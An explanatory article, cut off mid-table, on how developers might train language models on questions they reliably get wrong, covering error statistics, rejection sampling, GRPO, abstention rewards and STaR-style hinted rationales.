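# What a language model should be trained to say on questions it reliably gets wrong

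## Questions a model gets wrong almost every time

A language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants like ChatGPT and Claude, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. These models answer most everyday questions correctly, but they get some questions wrong nearly every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. A model was asked which moon we see when the earth is between the moon and the sun, and it kept answering "a new moon". The correct answer is a full moon, because we see the side of the moon that the sun lights. A new moon occurs when the moon is between the earth and the sun.

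Developers can leave a question like this out of training, or they can train the model to give the right answer with an explanation, say "I don't know", or attach a probability to its answer. The choice depends on the kind of error and what training can do about it.

### How many failures make a question reliably wrong

A model's replies to a question vary because the program picks each next piece of text partly at random, from candidates weighted by probability. Every question therefore has a success rate *p*, the chance that a single reply is correct. A question the model reliably gets wrong is one with a known answer and a *p* close to zero. This rate can change with the model, the wording of the question or the sampling settings.

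We can only estimate *p* from samples, and a few failures leave it uncertain. The chance of failing 16 times in a row is $(1-p)^{16}$, which stays above 5% until *p* passes about 0.17. So a model that fails all 16 tries may still, at 95% confidence, be right up to 17% of the time. This upper bound is 31% after eight straight failures and 9% after 32. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 straight failures.

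Training runs rarely draw that many replies per question. Eight or 16 are usual, according to Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They calculate that if a model solves a question one time in twenty, 66% of batches of eight replies will contain no correct answer, as will 44% of batches of 16. They also followed 265 mathematics problems that a small open model had failed in all 256 attempts. After two passes of training on other problems, the model solved 70 of the 265 at least once in 256 new attempts. It solved 43 of those exactly once, which could easily be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the 27 it solved more than once.

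A second example spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put this to 53 models, once each and then ten times each. In the ten-try round, 33 models never gave the right answer, "drive", and five always did. Single tries were a poor guide to these results. GLM-4.7 failed its first try and then got six out of ten, while Sonar passed its first and then failed all ten. The 33 models that never said "drive" might still do so sometimes, since ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

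### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

A model can be reliably wrong in two ways. On the moon question, it gives the same wrong answer each time. Tan and colleagues call this a self-consistent error. They test for it by taking the model's most probable answer, sampling 15 more at random, and requiring all 16 to be wrong and to mean the same thing. On other questions, a model gives a different wrong answer each time, such as a new date whenever someone asks for an obscure person's birthday.

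The distinction matters because anyone comparing a model's replies can take disagreement as a warning, but a self-consistent error gives no such warning. Self-consistent errors may also be getting more common as models reason at length. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found that two wrong answers from the same model coincide more often when it reasons first. Tan and colleagues class all other wrong answers as "inconsistent" errors, including those on questions the model sometimes gets right, so their class is wider than the set of reliably wrong questions with varying answers.

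Questions with no answer are a separate matter. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice item that asks for an electron's time of flight but gives neither a distance nor any timing data. The model replied that nobody could determine the answer, and the grader marked it wrong for not choosing 33 nanoseconds. Declining to answer such a question is correct. The moon question is hard to handle because it has a right answer that the model doesn't give.

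### Where the errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest two sources for repeated errors. The first is common misconceptions. When asked for the lightest of the widely used structural metals, a model says aluminium, as various blogs do, but the answer is magnesium. The second is confusion between closely related concepts, which they illustrate with the moon question. They present both as case studies because tracing an error to its origin would require access to the full training data.

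Rare facts are a better understood source of error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analyse pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. They prove, in a simplified setting, that the rate of false answers about arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely miss a country's capital, which appears many times. These wrong answers should tend to vary, because nothing in the text makes one wrong date more likely than another. Kalai and colleagues also identify poor representation as a source of error. For example, models read text in chunks of several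 letters, which makes counting letters awkward.

Models can also get a question wrong because they follow a faulty procedure. The car wash answer seems to come from a rule of thumb, "short distance, so walk". In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this rule in seven open models by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared the results with a question about going to a coffee shop, where walking is fine. The preference for walking faded with distance along much the same curve in both cases. Distance would have made no difference to the car wash answer if the need to bring the car had decided it, but that need only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount. For six of the seven models, the shift was too small to change the answer at 100 metres, and they switched to "drive" somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

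A procedure can also fail at the last step. Ansari and colleagues report that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts at one physics problem. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model added their reciprocals, 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128.

A model often defends a wrong answer with a fluent rationale, which is the written reasoning it gives before or with the answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) sorted the failed replies to the car wash question in one set of trials. About 70% relied on distance alone, while some 20% added supporting arguments about fuel and the environment. The remaining 10% or so mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

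A model can also reach a right answer by a faulty procedure. Li and colleagues built pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes an unstated requirement and reverses the sensible choice. Claude Opus 4.6 took the requirement into account every time it applied, but also acted as if it applied in 18% of trials where the edit had removed it. Someone who trains a model to say "drive" to the car wash would do well to also test it on a trip there for a gift card, which doesn't require bringing the car.

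### When the answer key is wrong

Sometimes a model is reliably marked wrong because of a flaw in the question, the reference answer or the grading. Ansari and colleagues had physicists review 250 questions from four benchmarks on which graders had marked GPT-5.6-Sol wrong. In 143 cases the question or its reference answer was defective, and in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. The other 12, under 5%, were real mistakes. On two of the benchmarks, the model had been marked wrong five times in a row on each question, which is closer to the definition used here. Of those 154 questions, 11 were real mistakes.

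One reference answer was $-\sqrt{2}$ for a ratio of two quantities that can't be negative. The model's answer, $2-\sqrt{2}$, was right. In another case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the same quantity was written in the answer key as $\sqrt{6}P/18$.

The reviewers first disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that two people checked, but 34 of those disagreements were only about whether the question or the grader was at fault. The choice of model limits the finding more. A strong model makes few mistakes, so bad answer keys account for a large share of its failures. A weaker model's failures will include a larger share of real errors. Still, anyone who collects questions a model reliably gets wrong for training has to check the answer key first, or the model will be trained to give wrong answers such as $-\sqrt{2}$.

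### What training does with one question

After pretraining, a model continues text but has not yet learned to answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later training stages, lists three in their usual order: supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. These stages handle the moon question very differently.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on written examples. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes these as pairs of a prompt and a response, which the model learns to reproduce by predicting the next piece of text, as in pretraining. If a trainer writes "a full moon" as the response to the question, training makes each piece of that reply more probable, regardless of what the model would have answered. The method can therefore teach any reply, including "I don't know" or a false answer.

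In preference training, the trainer supplies two answers to each question and a judgment of which is better. *WildTrace* (2026) describes this format for direct preference optimization, a common version that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. An older version first trains a second program, a reward model, to imitate people's judgments, then uses its scores to train the language model. If both sampled answers to the moon question say "new moon", but one is curt and the other gives a neat account of shadows, the neat one will probably be preferred, and training will move the model towards a better-written wrong answer.

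Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, and in the form that matters most here a program checks them against a known answer. The simplest score is a binary reward, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, abstention included. Group-relative training, of which GRPO is the best-known version, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

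Here $r_i$ is the reward for one attempt, $\bar{r}$ the group's average and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If one of eight attempts gives the correct answer, "full moon", it scores about +2.6 and each of the seven wrong ones about −0.4, so the update strongly favors the correct answer. If all eight answer "new moon", every reward equals the average and every $A_i$ is zero. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a group degenerate because it takes as much compute to generate as any other but contributes no training signal. With a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight are degenerate. An attempt that answered "I don't know" would not help either, since a binary reward gives it the same zero as "new moon".

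### Ten questions, scored three ways

Suppose a model answers ten questions, one of them about the moon, and writes its stated confidence beside each answer, meaning the probability that the answer is right. It writes 80% beside five answers, and four of those are right. It writes 40% beside the other five, and two are right. This model has perfect calibration: its stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues use the comparison with weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast gave a 70% chance. (Ten answers are far too few to establish calibration in practice.)

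Suppose the one wrong answer in the 80% group is "new moon". Calibration is still perfect, because it is a property of groups of answers. A group can be well calibrated even if it includes a question that the model answers with high confidence and reliably gets wrong.

The model could also decline to answer some of the ten questions. This is called selective prediction, and it usually works by setting a cut-off on some measure of uncertainty, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes. Two numbers summarize the result: coverage, which is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives the formulas for both.

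| What the model does | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 6 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 40% |
| Answers only at 80% confidence | 4 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 20% |
| Abstains on exactly the four errors | 6 | 0 | 4 | 60% | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | undefined |

The cut-off halves the risk, but it also discards two correct answers and keeps the wrong answer "new moon". The third row shows the desired result, which requires a signal that separates the moon question from the six the model gets right.

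### Four replies to the moon question

The four choices lead to four different replies:

- "A new moon." If the trainer leaves the question out, nothing in training corrects this answer.
- "A full moon. The earth is in the middle, so we see the side that the sun lights." A person can write the explanation, or the model can write it after seeing the correct answer, as in a method called STaR.
- "I don't know."
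- "A new moon, with a 20% chance of being right." The 20% is only an illustration, and where an honest number would come from is much of the difficulty.

People who defend these replies disagree about three things, one of which is whether a model can recognise an error it makes every time. Both "I don't know" and a low stated probability seem to require some difference inside the model between the moon question and questions it answers correctly. Without that difference, a trainer can still train the model to abstain on the moon question, but there is little reason to expect it to abstain on other questions it gets wrong in the same way.

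They also disagree about whether training rewards being right or sounding right. An explanation of the full moon is worth teaching if the model learns the geometry, but if it learns only how explanations sound, it may still wrongly answer "new moon" and defend that answer more convincingly.

The third dispute is over how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining. In the ten-question example, the cut-off removed two correct answers and let through the error that prompted it. Defenders of "I don't know" think better training can avoid most of that loss, while critics expect the model to decline questions it could have answered.

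## Leave the failed questions out of training

A trainer can drop the moon question and train the model only on questions it already answers correctly at least some of the time. This doesn't correct the error directly, but it keeps bad explanations out of the training data and avoids training the model to make statements it has no basis for.

### Keeping only the right answers

The usual way to do this is rejection sampling. The model answers each question many times, a program compares the answers with the key, and the trainer fine-tunes the model on the replies that got it right. For a question $x$ with sampled replies $\mathcal{Y}(x)$, *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines the kept set as

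$$\mathcal{Y}^+(x) = \{\,y \in \mathcal{Y}(x) : \mathrm{corr}(y) = 1\,\}$$

where $\mathrm{corr}(y)$ is 1 if the final answer is correct. For a reliably wrong question this set is usually empty, so the question drops out of the data without anyone choosing to remove it. STaR applies the same filter before it turns to hints.

The model wrote every remaining rationale without help, and each one led to the right answer, so any defence of "new moon" is excluded, however fluent. Some faulty reasoning remains, because a model can reach a right answer by a wrong procedure, but the trainer adds no new false reasons. The model may also still improve on the dropped questions. After training on other problems, a small model studied by Chen and colleagues solved some that it had always failed before.

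The filter also removes questions that the model could have learned from. *DART-Math* (2024) found that a mathematics training set built with rejection sampling had lost over half of the hardest questions. Yet with enough attempts, models could produce a correct answer to more than 99% of a sample of test questions from the same source.

In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) measured the effect on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each of 100 counting problems. About a third of the problems were hard, meaning the model had solved them at most once in eight tries. These hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers, and five of the 100 problems supplied none. The original model scored 29% on hard test problems. It scored between 23% and 30% after rejection sampling, depending on which training problems were selected, and between 41% and 58% after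 GRPO.

Chaudhry's version drew all its samples once, before training, and didn't cap the number of answers per problem, so easy problems dominated. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, drew new samples from the current model throughout training and had a pool of about 860,000 problems. Their better variant of rejection sampling came within a point of GRPO on both models they tried. The weakness Chaudhry found may therefore come more from how the training was set up than from learning only from correct answers.

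### What new facts do to old ones

Filtering can also protect what the model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on short factual questions such as where a town is. Before training, they collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten sets of worked examples, and called the question Unknown if every answer was wrong. By this strict test, the model reliably got 36% of the questions wrong.

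Gekhman and colleagues then varied the share of Unknown questions in the training data. The model learned the answers to these questions slowly. When training stopped at the point of best accuracy on separate questions, after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes the model had memorised all the training data, and the Unknown questions clearly reduced its accuracy. On test questions that the original model had firmly known, a model trained only on Unknown questions was right 96% of the time at the earlier stopping point and 56% of the time after 50 passes.

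A simple equation fitted the accuracy of their models closely:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the Known and Unknown training questions that the model has learned to answer, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Learning one Unknown answer roughly cancels the benefit of learning one Known answer.

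The model reached a higher test accuracy when trained on questions it sometimes got right (43.6%) than when trained only on questions it always got right (40.5%). A good filter would therefore keep the questions a model sometimes gets right and remove those it always fails.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same damage in newer models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They trained the models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known before this training. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. Accuracy didn't fall when the training data contained only known facts.

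Their explanation weakens part of the argument for filtering, though. Gekhman and colleagues had suggested that the model picks up a habit of giving answers without grounds. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". A habit of groundless answering should develop equally in both cases. But learning a million facts about places with realistic names lowered the model's accuracy on real places by 39 points, while learning a million facts about places with codes lowered it by at most 4. The more likely cause is interference. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece disturbs what it has stored about Milan.

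A trainer can reduce this interference without dropping the questions. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy, a technique called self-distillation. The loss shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. The damage also depends on the number of new facts. Training on ten thousand facts about realistic names caused a loss of about 10 points, so correcting the answers to a handful of questions like the moon one should do very little damage. Protecting old knowledge is therefore a good reason to filter thousands of obscure facts out of ordinary fine-tuning, but not to leave out a few important corrections.

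### Eight wrong answers in a group

Group-relative training with a binary reward skips reliably wrong questions even if the trainer leaves them in. When all eight attempts at the moon question give "a new moon", the score $A_i$ of each attempt, known as its advantage, is strictly speaking

$$A_i = \frac{0 - 0}{0}$$

which is undefined. Programmers settle the matter by convention. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) sets every advantage in such a group to zero, while *ThinkPrior* (2026) adds 0.0001 to the denominator, which gives $0/0.0001 = 0$. Either way, the model learns nothing from the question.

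Penalizing wrong answers more heavily doesn't help, because if every attempt scores −3, the average is also −3 and every difference is still zero. The group needs at least one attempt with a different score. That could be a correct answer, or an abstention under a three-way reward, which ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

One correct answer is enough to change the picture completely. *ThinkPrior* measures the signal in a group by adding up the squared advantages. For a group of eight, the sum is 7 whether one attempt is correct or four are, and it is 0 if none are. At a success rate $p$, the chance that a group of eight carries no signal is

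$$s(p) = p^8 + (1-p)^8$$

where the first term covers groups in which every attempt is right. The chance is under 1% at $p = 50\%$. At $p = 0.1\%$, training would have to visit the question about 125 times, on average, before a group contained a correct answer.

The wording of the prompt can determine whether training skips a question. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with about a billion parameters got only 0.08% of its answers to school mathematics problems right, which left 99.4% of answer groups without a training signal. Many of its replies copied the requested format without answering the question. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then carried a signal.

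Some versions of this training also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) examined 190 mathematics problems on which 512 attempts had either all succeeded or all failed. The advantages on these problems were zero, so the penalty dominated the updates. On the moon question, the only direct effect would then be to pull the model back towards the original model, which answered "new moon".

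Skipping failed questions can still be better than punishing every wrong answer. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with Reinforce, an older method. Their version of Reinforce gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, without comparing attempts within a group. When every attempt is wrong, it makes each of them less probable without directly reinforcing a correct answer. A model trained with Reinforce averaged 53.9% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 56.3% with GRPO. For a smaller model, the figures were 24.2% and 28.4%. Xiong and colleagues traced most of the gap to questions on which every attempt was wrong. Reinforce matched GRPO when they removed those questions and the ones on which every attempt was right.

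The evidence that skipping does harm is weaker. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models with a larger share of all-wrong questions performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. But weaker models fail more questions, so this correlation would appear even if skipping were harmless. In Chaudhry's runs on problems of mixed difficulty, the share of groups without a signal rose from 26–29% early in training to 61–70% at the end, partly because the model solved more of the problems on every attempt. Removing problems with all-right or all-wrong results before training changed GRPO's accuracy by only about a point.

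### What the model answers instead

People will still ask questions that were left out of training, and the model will still answer them in a way that depends partly on its other training examples. This objection goes back to Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and on TriviaQA, a set of short-answer trivia questions.

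Before fine-tuning, they measured how unfamiliar each question was to the model. For TriviaQA, they sampled 12 answers and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. For MMLU, they called it unfamiliar if the model gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. Both definitions include many questions that the model often gets right, so they cover much more than the questions it reliably gets wrong.

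Kang and colleagues reasoned that fine-tuning can strengthen a link between a question and its answer if the model already has one. On an unfamiliar question there is little to strengthen, but the model can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. They call the result a "blind guess". If $U$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, the guess is the distribution over answers, $Q$, that has the lowest total training loss $L$ on them:

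$$Q^{*} = \arg\min_{Q} \sum_{i \in U} L(Q, s_i)$$

Each example $i$ has a question $x_i$ and a training signal $s_i$, which is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. The guess is blind because $Q$ doesn't depend on $x_i$, so the same distribution has to serve for every unfamiliar question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best $Q$ matches the mix of target answers in $U$. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would fall back on this mix when later given other unfamiliar questions.

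An experiment on MMLU tested the prediction by changing how often each letter was the correct answer in the training data. One model trained on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second model's familiar questions had the same even spread, but half of its unfamiliar questions had the answer B and the other half C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached half B and half C. This happened even when the correct answer was A or D.

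On TriviaQA, they trained three models with different labels:

| Answers in the training data | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| The correct answer to familiar questions, "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones | More and more "I don't know" |
| "I don't know" to equally many questions, picked at random, and the correct answer to the rest | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

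The random labels are an important control. The last two models were trained on "I don't know" equally often, but only one learned to say it on questions it couldn't answer, so the choice of which questions to label made the difference.

### When guessing beats abstaining

Kang and colleagues then repeated the test with reinforcement learning. They let the model abstain by choosing a fifth option, E, on MMLU or by answering "I don't know" on TriviaQA. They used two reward functions that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but one gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0.

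Someone who picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time, so a guess on MMLU scores on average

$$\tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-3) = 0.5 - 2.25 = -1.75$$

This is between −3 and 0, so guessing beats abstaining under the first reward function but not under the second. More generally, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$ on average. That is above −3 whenever $p$ is above zero, but above 0 only when $p$ is above 60%.

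On unfamiliar questions, the models trained with the first reward function increasingly guessed, and those trained with the second increasingly abstained. Both still favored the correct answer on familiar questions. Kang and colleagues had started from models that already abstained about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA, because reinforcement learning can't reward abstaining if the model never does it.

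The first reward function is the ordinary binary reward multiplied by 5, minus 3. Group-relative training cancels out such changes of scale, so a binary reward should favor guessing for the same reason. The model learns nothing from eight wrong answers to the moon question. But on a question it sometimes gets right, an "I don't know" scores below the group's average and becomes less probable. The model can then carry the habit of always answering from those questions over to the ones that training skipped.

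Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in reward models. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers generally, including false ones. They avoided this by training the reward model on answers that Llama 2 7B itself had written, which were mostly wrong when the subject was unfamiliar. Reinforcement learning with this reward model produced biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for a reward model trained on another model's answers and 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

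These results apply more clearly to obscure birthdays than to the moon question. A model guesses blindly when it has little to go on, but on the moon question it seems to have a strong association that is wrong. The unfamiliarity scores don't separate these two cases. A model that never trains on the moon question will probably keep answering "new moon" because nothing has corrected it.

### Tests on newer models

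Kang and colleagues changed the labels on unfamiliar questions but never trained a model on short answers with those questions removed. Gekhman and colleagues ran that experiment. Their best filtered training set contained the questions that the model sometimes got right. After training on it, the model answered only 1% of Unknown test questions correctly. Filtering preserved the model's other knowledge but corrected almost none of its reliable errors.

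Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed individual claims from the answers used to train Qwen 3 4B, rather than removing whole questions. They then asked the model for short biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, evidence supported 36% of its claims. An existing method that removes claims the model gives a low probability raised this to 45%, but the model still declined only 3 of the 500 requests.

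Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment close to Kang's control. All their training sets contained the same 302 refusals, for prompts where filtering left too little to give an answer, along with 1,777 ordinary answers. The sets differed only in the share of factual claims in those ordinary answers that the model had already learned.

| Known claims in the ordinary answers | Biographies declined, of 500 | Claims supported | Number of supported claims |
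|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

This fits the blind-guess account well. If the ordinary answers contain only known claims, the training examples on unfamiliar subjects are refusals. If those answers also assert unknown claims, most of the examples on unfamiliar subjects are confident statements, and the 302 refusals have little effect. The average number of claims per answer also varied, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the change from 4 refusals to 214. The model became more cautious, but it also gave far fewer supported facts.

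The reinforcement learning result has also held up. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. They added an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model didn't know. After training, Llama 3.1 8B declined at most 1% of the unanswerable questions in three test sets. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, the same model declined between 70% and 79%. The training problems were all mathematical, but one of the test sets was factual, so the refusals carried over to a different subject. Two other models improved by similar amounts, while the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed on mathematics. However, unanswerable questions may be easier to recognise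 than reliably wrong ones, because a model can detect the missing information from the question itself.

The size of the effect may depend on when the fine-tuning happens. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) compared fine-tuning on known and unknown facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, partly with Kang's biography task. Fine-tuning on known facts produced more accurate models, but the gap was smaller in versions that had already been trained to follow instructions. *SEAT* (2025) describes a related loss. Models that had said they didn't know an answer before fine-tuning on new facts gave confident, made-up answers afterwards, even about subjects that the new data didn't cover. The finding has therefore held in newer models, but Becker, Shi and their colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger models could behave differently.

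Filtering also throws away the questions that a trainer could use to teach abstention, as Gekhman and colleagues point out. In a training set that was half Unknown questions, they replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. With the true answers as labels, it had answered everything and got 43% right. The new labels made its answers more reliable, but it answered fewer of all the test questions correctly, about 36%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) reports a better tradeoff. Its method weights each training example by how well the model knows the answer and teaches "I don't know" where knowledge is missing. On questions like those in training, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

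## Teach the correct answer with an explanation built from it

A model can learn more from a question it always fails than from one it already answers correctly, and a trainer who knows the answer can make the question easier by revealing it. Suppose the question is which phase the moon is in when the earth is between it and the sun. The trainer tells the model that the answer is "a full moon" and asks it to explain why. The model can then work backwards from the answer. At a full moon we see the whole sunlit side, so the sun must be behind us, which puts the earth in the middle. If the model learns this explanation, it may also get related questions right, such as why a lunar eclipse can only happen at a full moon.

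The model itself writes the explanation, called a hinted rationale, after seeing the correct answer. The trainer then teaches the model to give that explanation without seeing the answer first.

### How STaR works

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the best-known version of this method. The trainer starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and a few worked examples that include rationales, then goes through these steps:

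1. The model reads the worked examples and writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. The trainer keeps the replies that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the trainer adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale. On a multiple-choice question, the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the right option.
4. The trainer keeps the hinted rationales that end in the correct answer and deletes the hints, so that each rationale follows the bare question.
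5. The trainer fine-tunes the original model on both sets of rationales.
6. The fine-tuned model goes back to the first step, and the loop continues until accuracy stops rising.

Zelikman and colleagues added the hints, which they call "rationalization", because without them the model stops improving once it solves no new questions. But they gave a hint after a single failed attempt, so the model would probably have got many of the hinted questions right on another try.

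### Why seeing the answer helps

Let $x$ be the question, $y$ its correct answer and $r$ a rationale. Without a hint, the model draws its rationales from the distribution $p(r \mid x)$. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that a hint gives access to $p(r \mid x, y)$ instead, which may be a better place to search. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(r \mid x, y) = \frac{p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

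Here $p(y \mid x, r)$ is the chance that the model gives the correct answer after writing $r$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is its overall success rate on the question. Suppose the model answers "a full moon" once in a thousand attempts. Dividing by 0.001 makes any rationale that always leads to "a full moon" a thousand times more probable, so one hinted attempt can produce a rationale that would take about a thousand unaided attempts.

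But a rationale can make the answer probable without giving a good reason for it. "The answer must be a full moon" makes the answer as probable as the geometry does, and the formula boosts both equally. The formula is also an idealisation, because a model with the answer in its prompt writes whatever tends to follow such a prompt, which may differ from what it would have written on the rare occasions when it succeeds unaided.

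### What the hints added in 2022

Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five answer options each, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Test | Fine-tuned on answers alone | STaR without hints | STaR with hints | Share of training questions added by hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
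| CommonsenseQA | 60.0% | 68.8% | 72.5% | 8.5% |
| GSM8K | 5.8% | 10.1% | 10.7% | 0.5% |

On CommonsenseQA, the hints brought GPT-J close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times its size. On GSM8K they raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, or about eight of the 1,319 test questions. The hints added fewer than 40 usable training examples there, presumably because GPT-J could seldom work out a solution even when given the answer.

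The clearest gain came in arithmetic, where the model had to write out the working for each sum. One round of training with hints raised its accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. The hints also let it learn sums of several lengths at once, whereas without them it generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

A trainer could instead skip the hints and sample more varied attempts until one succeeds. Zelikman and colleagues tried this by making the model's choice of words more random. This produced more correct answers that were reached by incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained on the first attempts alone.

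Even the best GPT-J model failed nearly nine out of ten school mathematics problems, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest. The loop is still used, and it still has the same weaknesses.

### Right answers with empty arguments

STaR assumes that a rationale ending in the correct answer is better than one that doesn't. This assumption holds up well in arithmetic, where a mistake in the working nearly always makes the answer wrong. It is less reliable on five-option questions, which a random guess gets right 20% of the time. It is least reliable when the model is given the correct answer as a hint, because the model can copy it.

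Zelikman and colleagues collected rationales that led to the right answer by bad reasoning. When asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that doing so would increase knowledge, and therefore chose "increased knowledge". When asked where a small dog would be barking after a squirrel ran home, it wrote, "Squirrels are not small dogs. Therefore, the answer is tree".

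In one experiment, some hints were left in the training data. The question was where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, but concluded that the answer was "train station", which matched the answer key. It had learned that the hinted answer is always right, whatever the argument.

People did like the explanations. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank three rationales for each question: one from GPT-J before training, one from GPT-J after STaR, and one by a person. They were 74% more likely to prefer the STaR rationale to the human one. But the human rationales came from a poor-quality crowdsourced collection in which one misspelled sentence appears over 400 times. The STaR rationales came from a model trained without hints and were for questions it had answered correctly. The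 study therefore provides little evidence about whether hinted rationales are good, and people can prefer an explanation because of how it reads.

### Certainty that came from the answer key

Even a valid rationale can teach a model to sound too certain if the model wrote it from a hint. The model could already see the answer, so it had no need to hesitate, try an alternative or turn back. Once the trainer deletes the hint, the model learns to respond to the question with the same certainty, even though it couldn't reliably find the answer by itself.

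In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much expressed doubt disappears, which they call the suppression of "epistemic verbalization". They gave 100 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open model that reasons at length before it answers, and varied the other information they gave it. They then counted how often it used ten words that tend to signal doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". Lengths are measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

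| Shown with the problem | Correct | Length | Doubt words per reply | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
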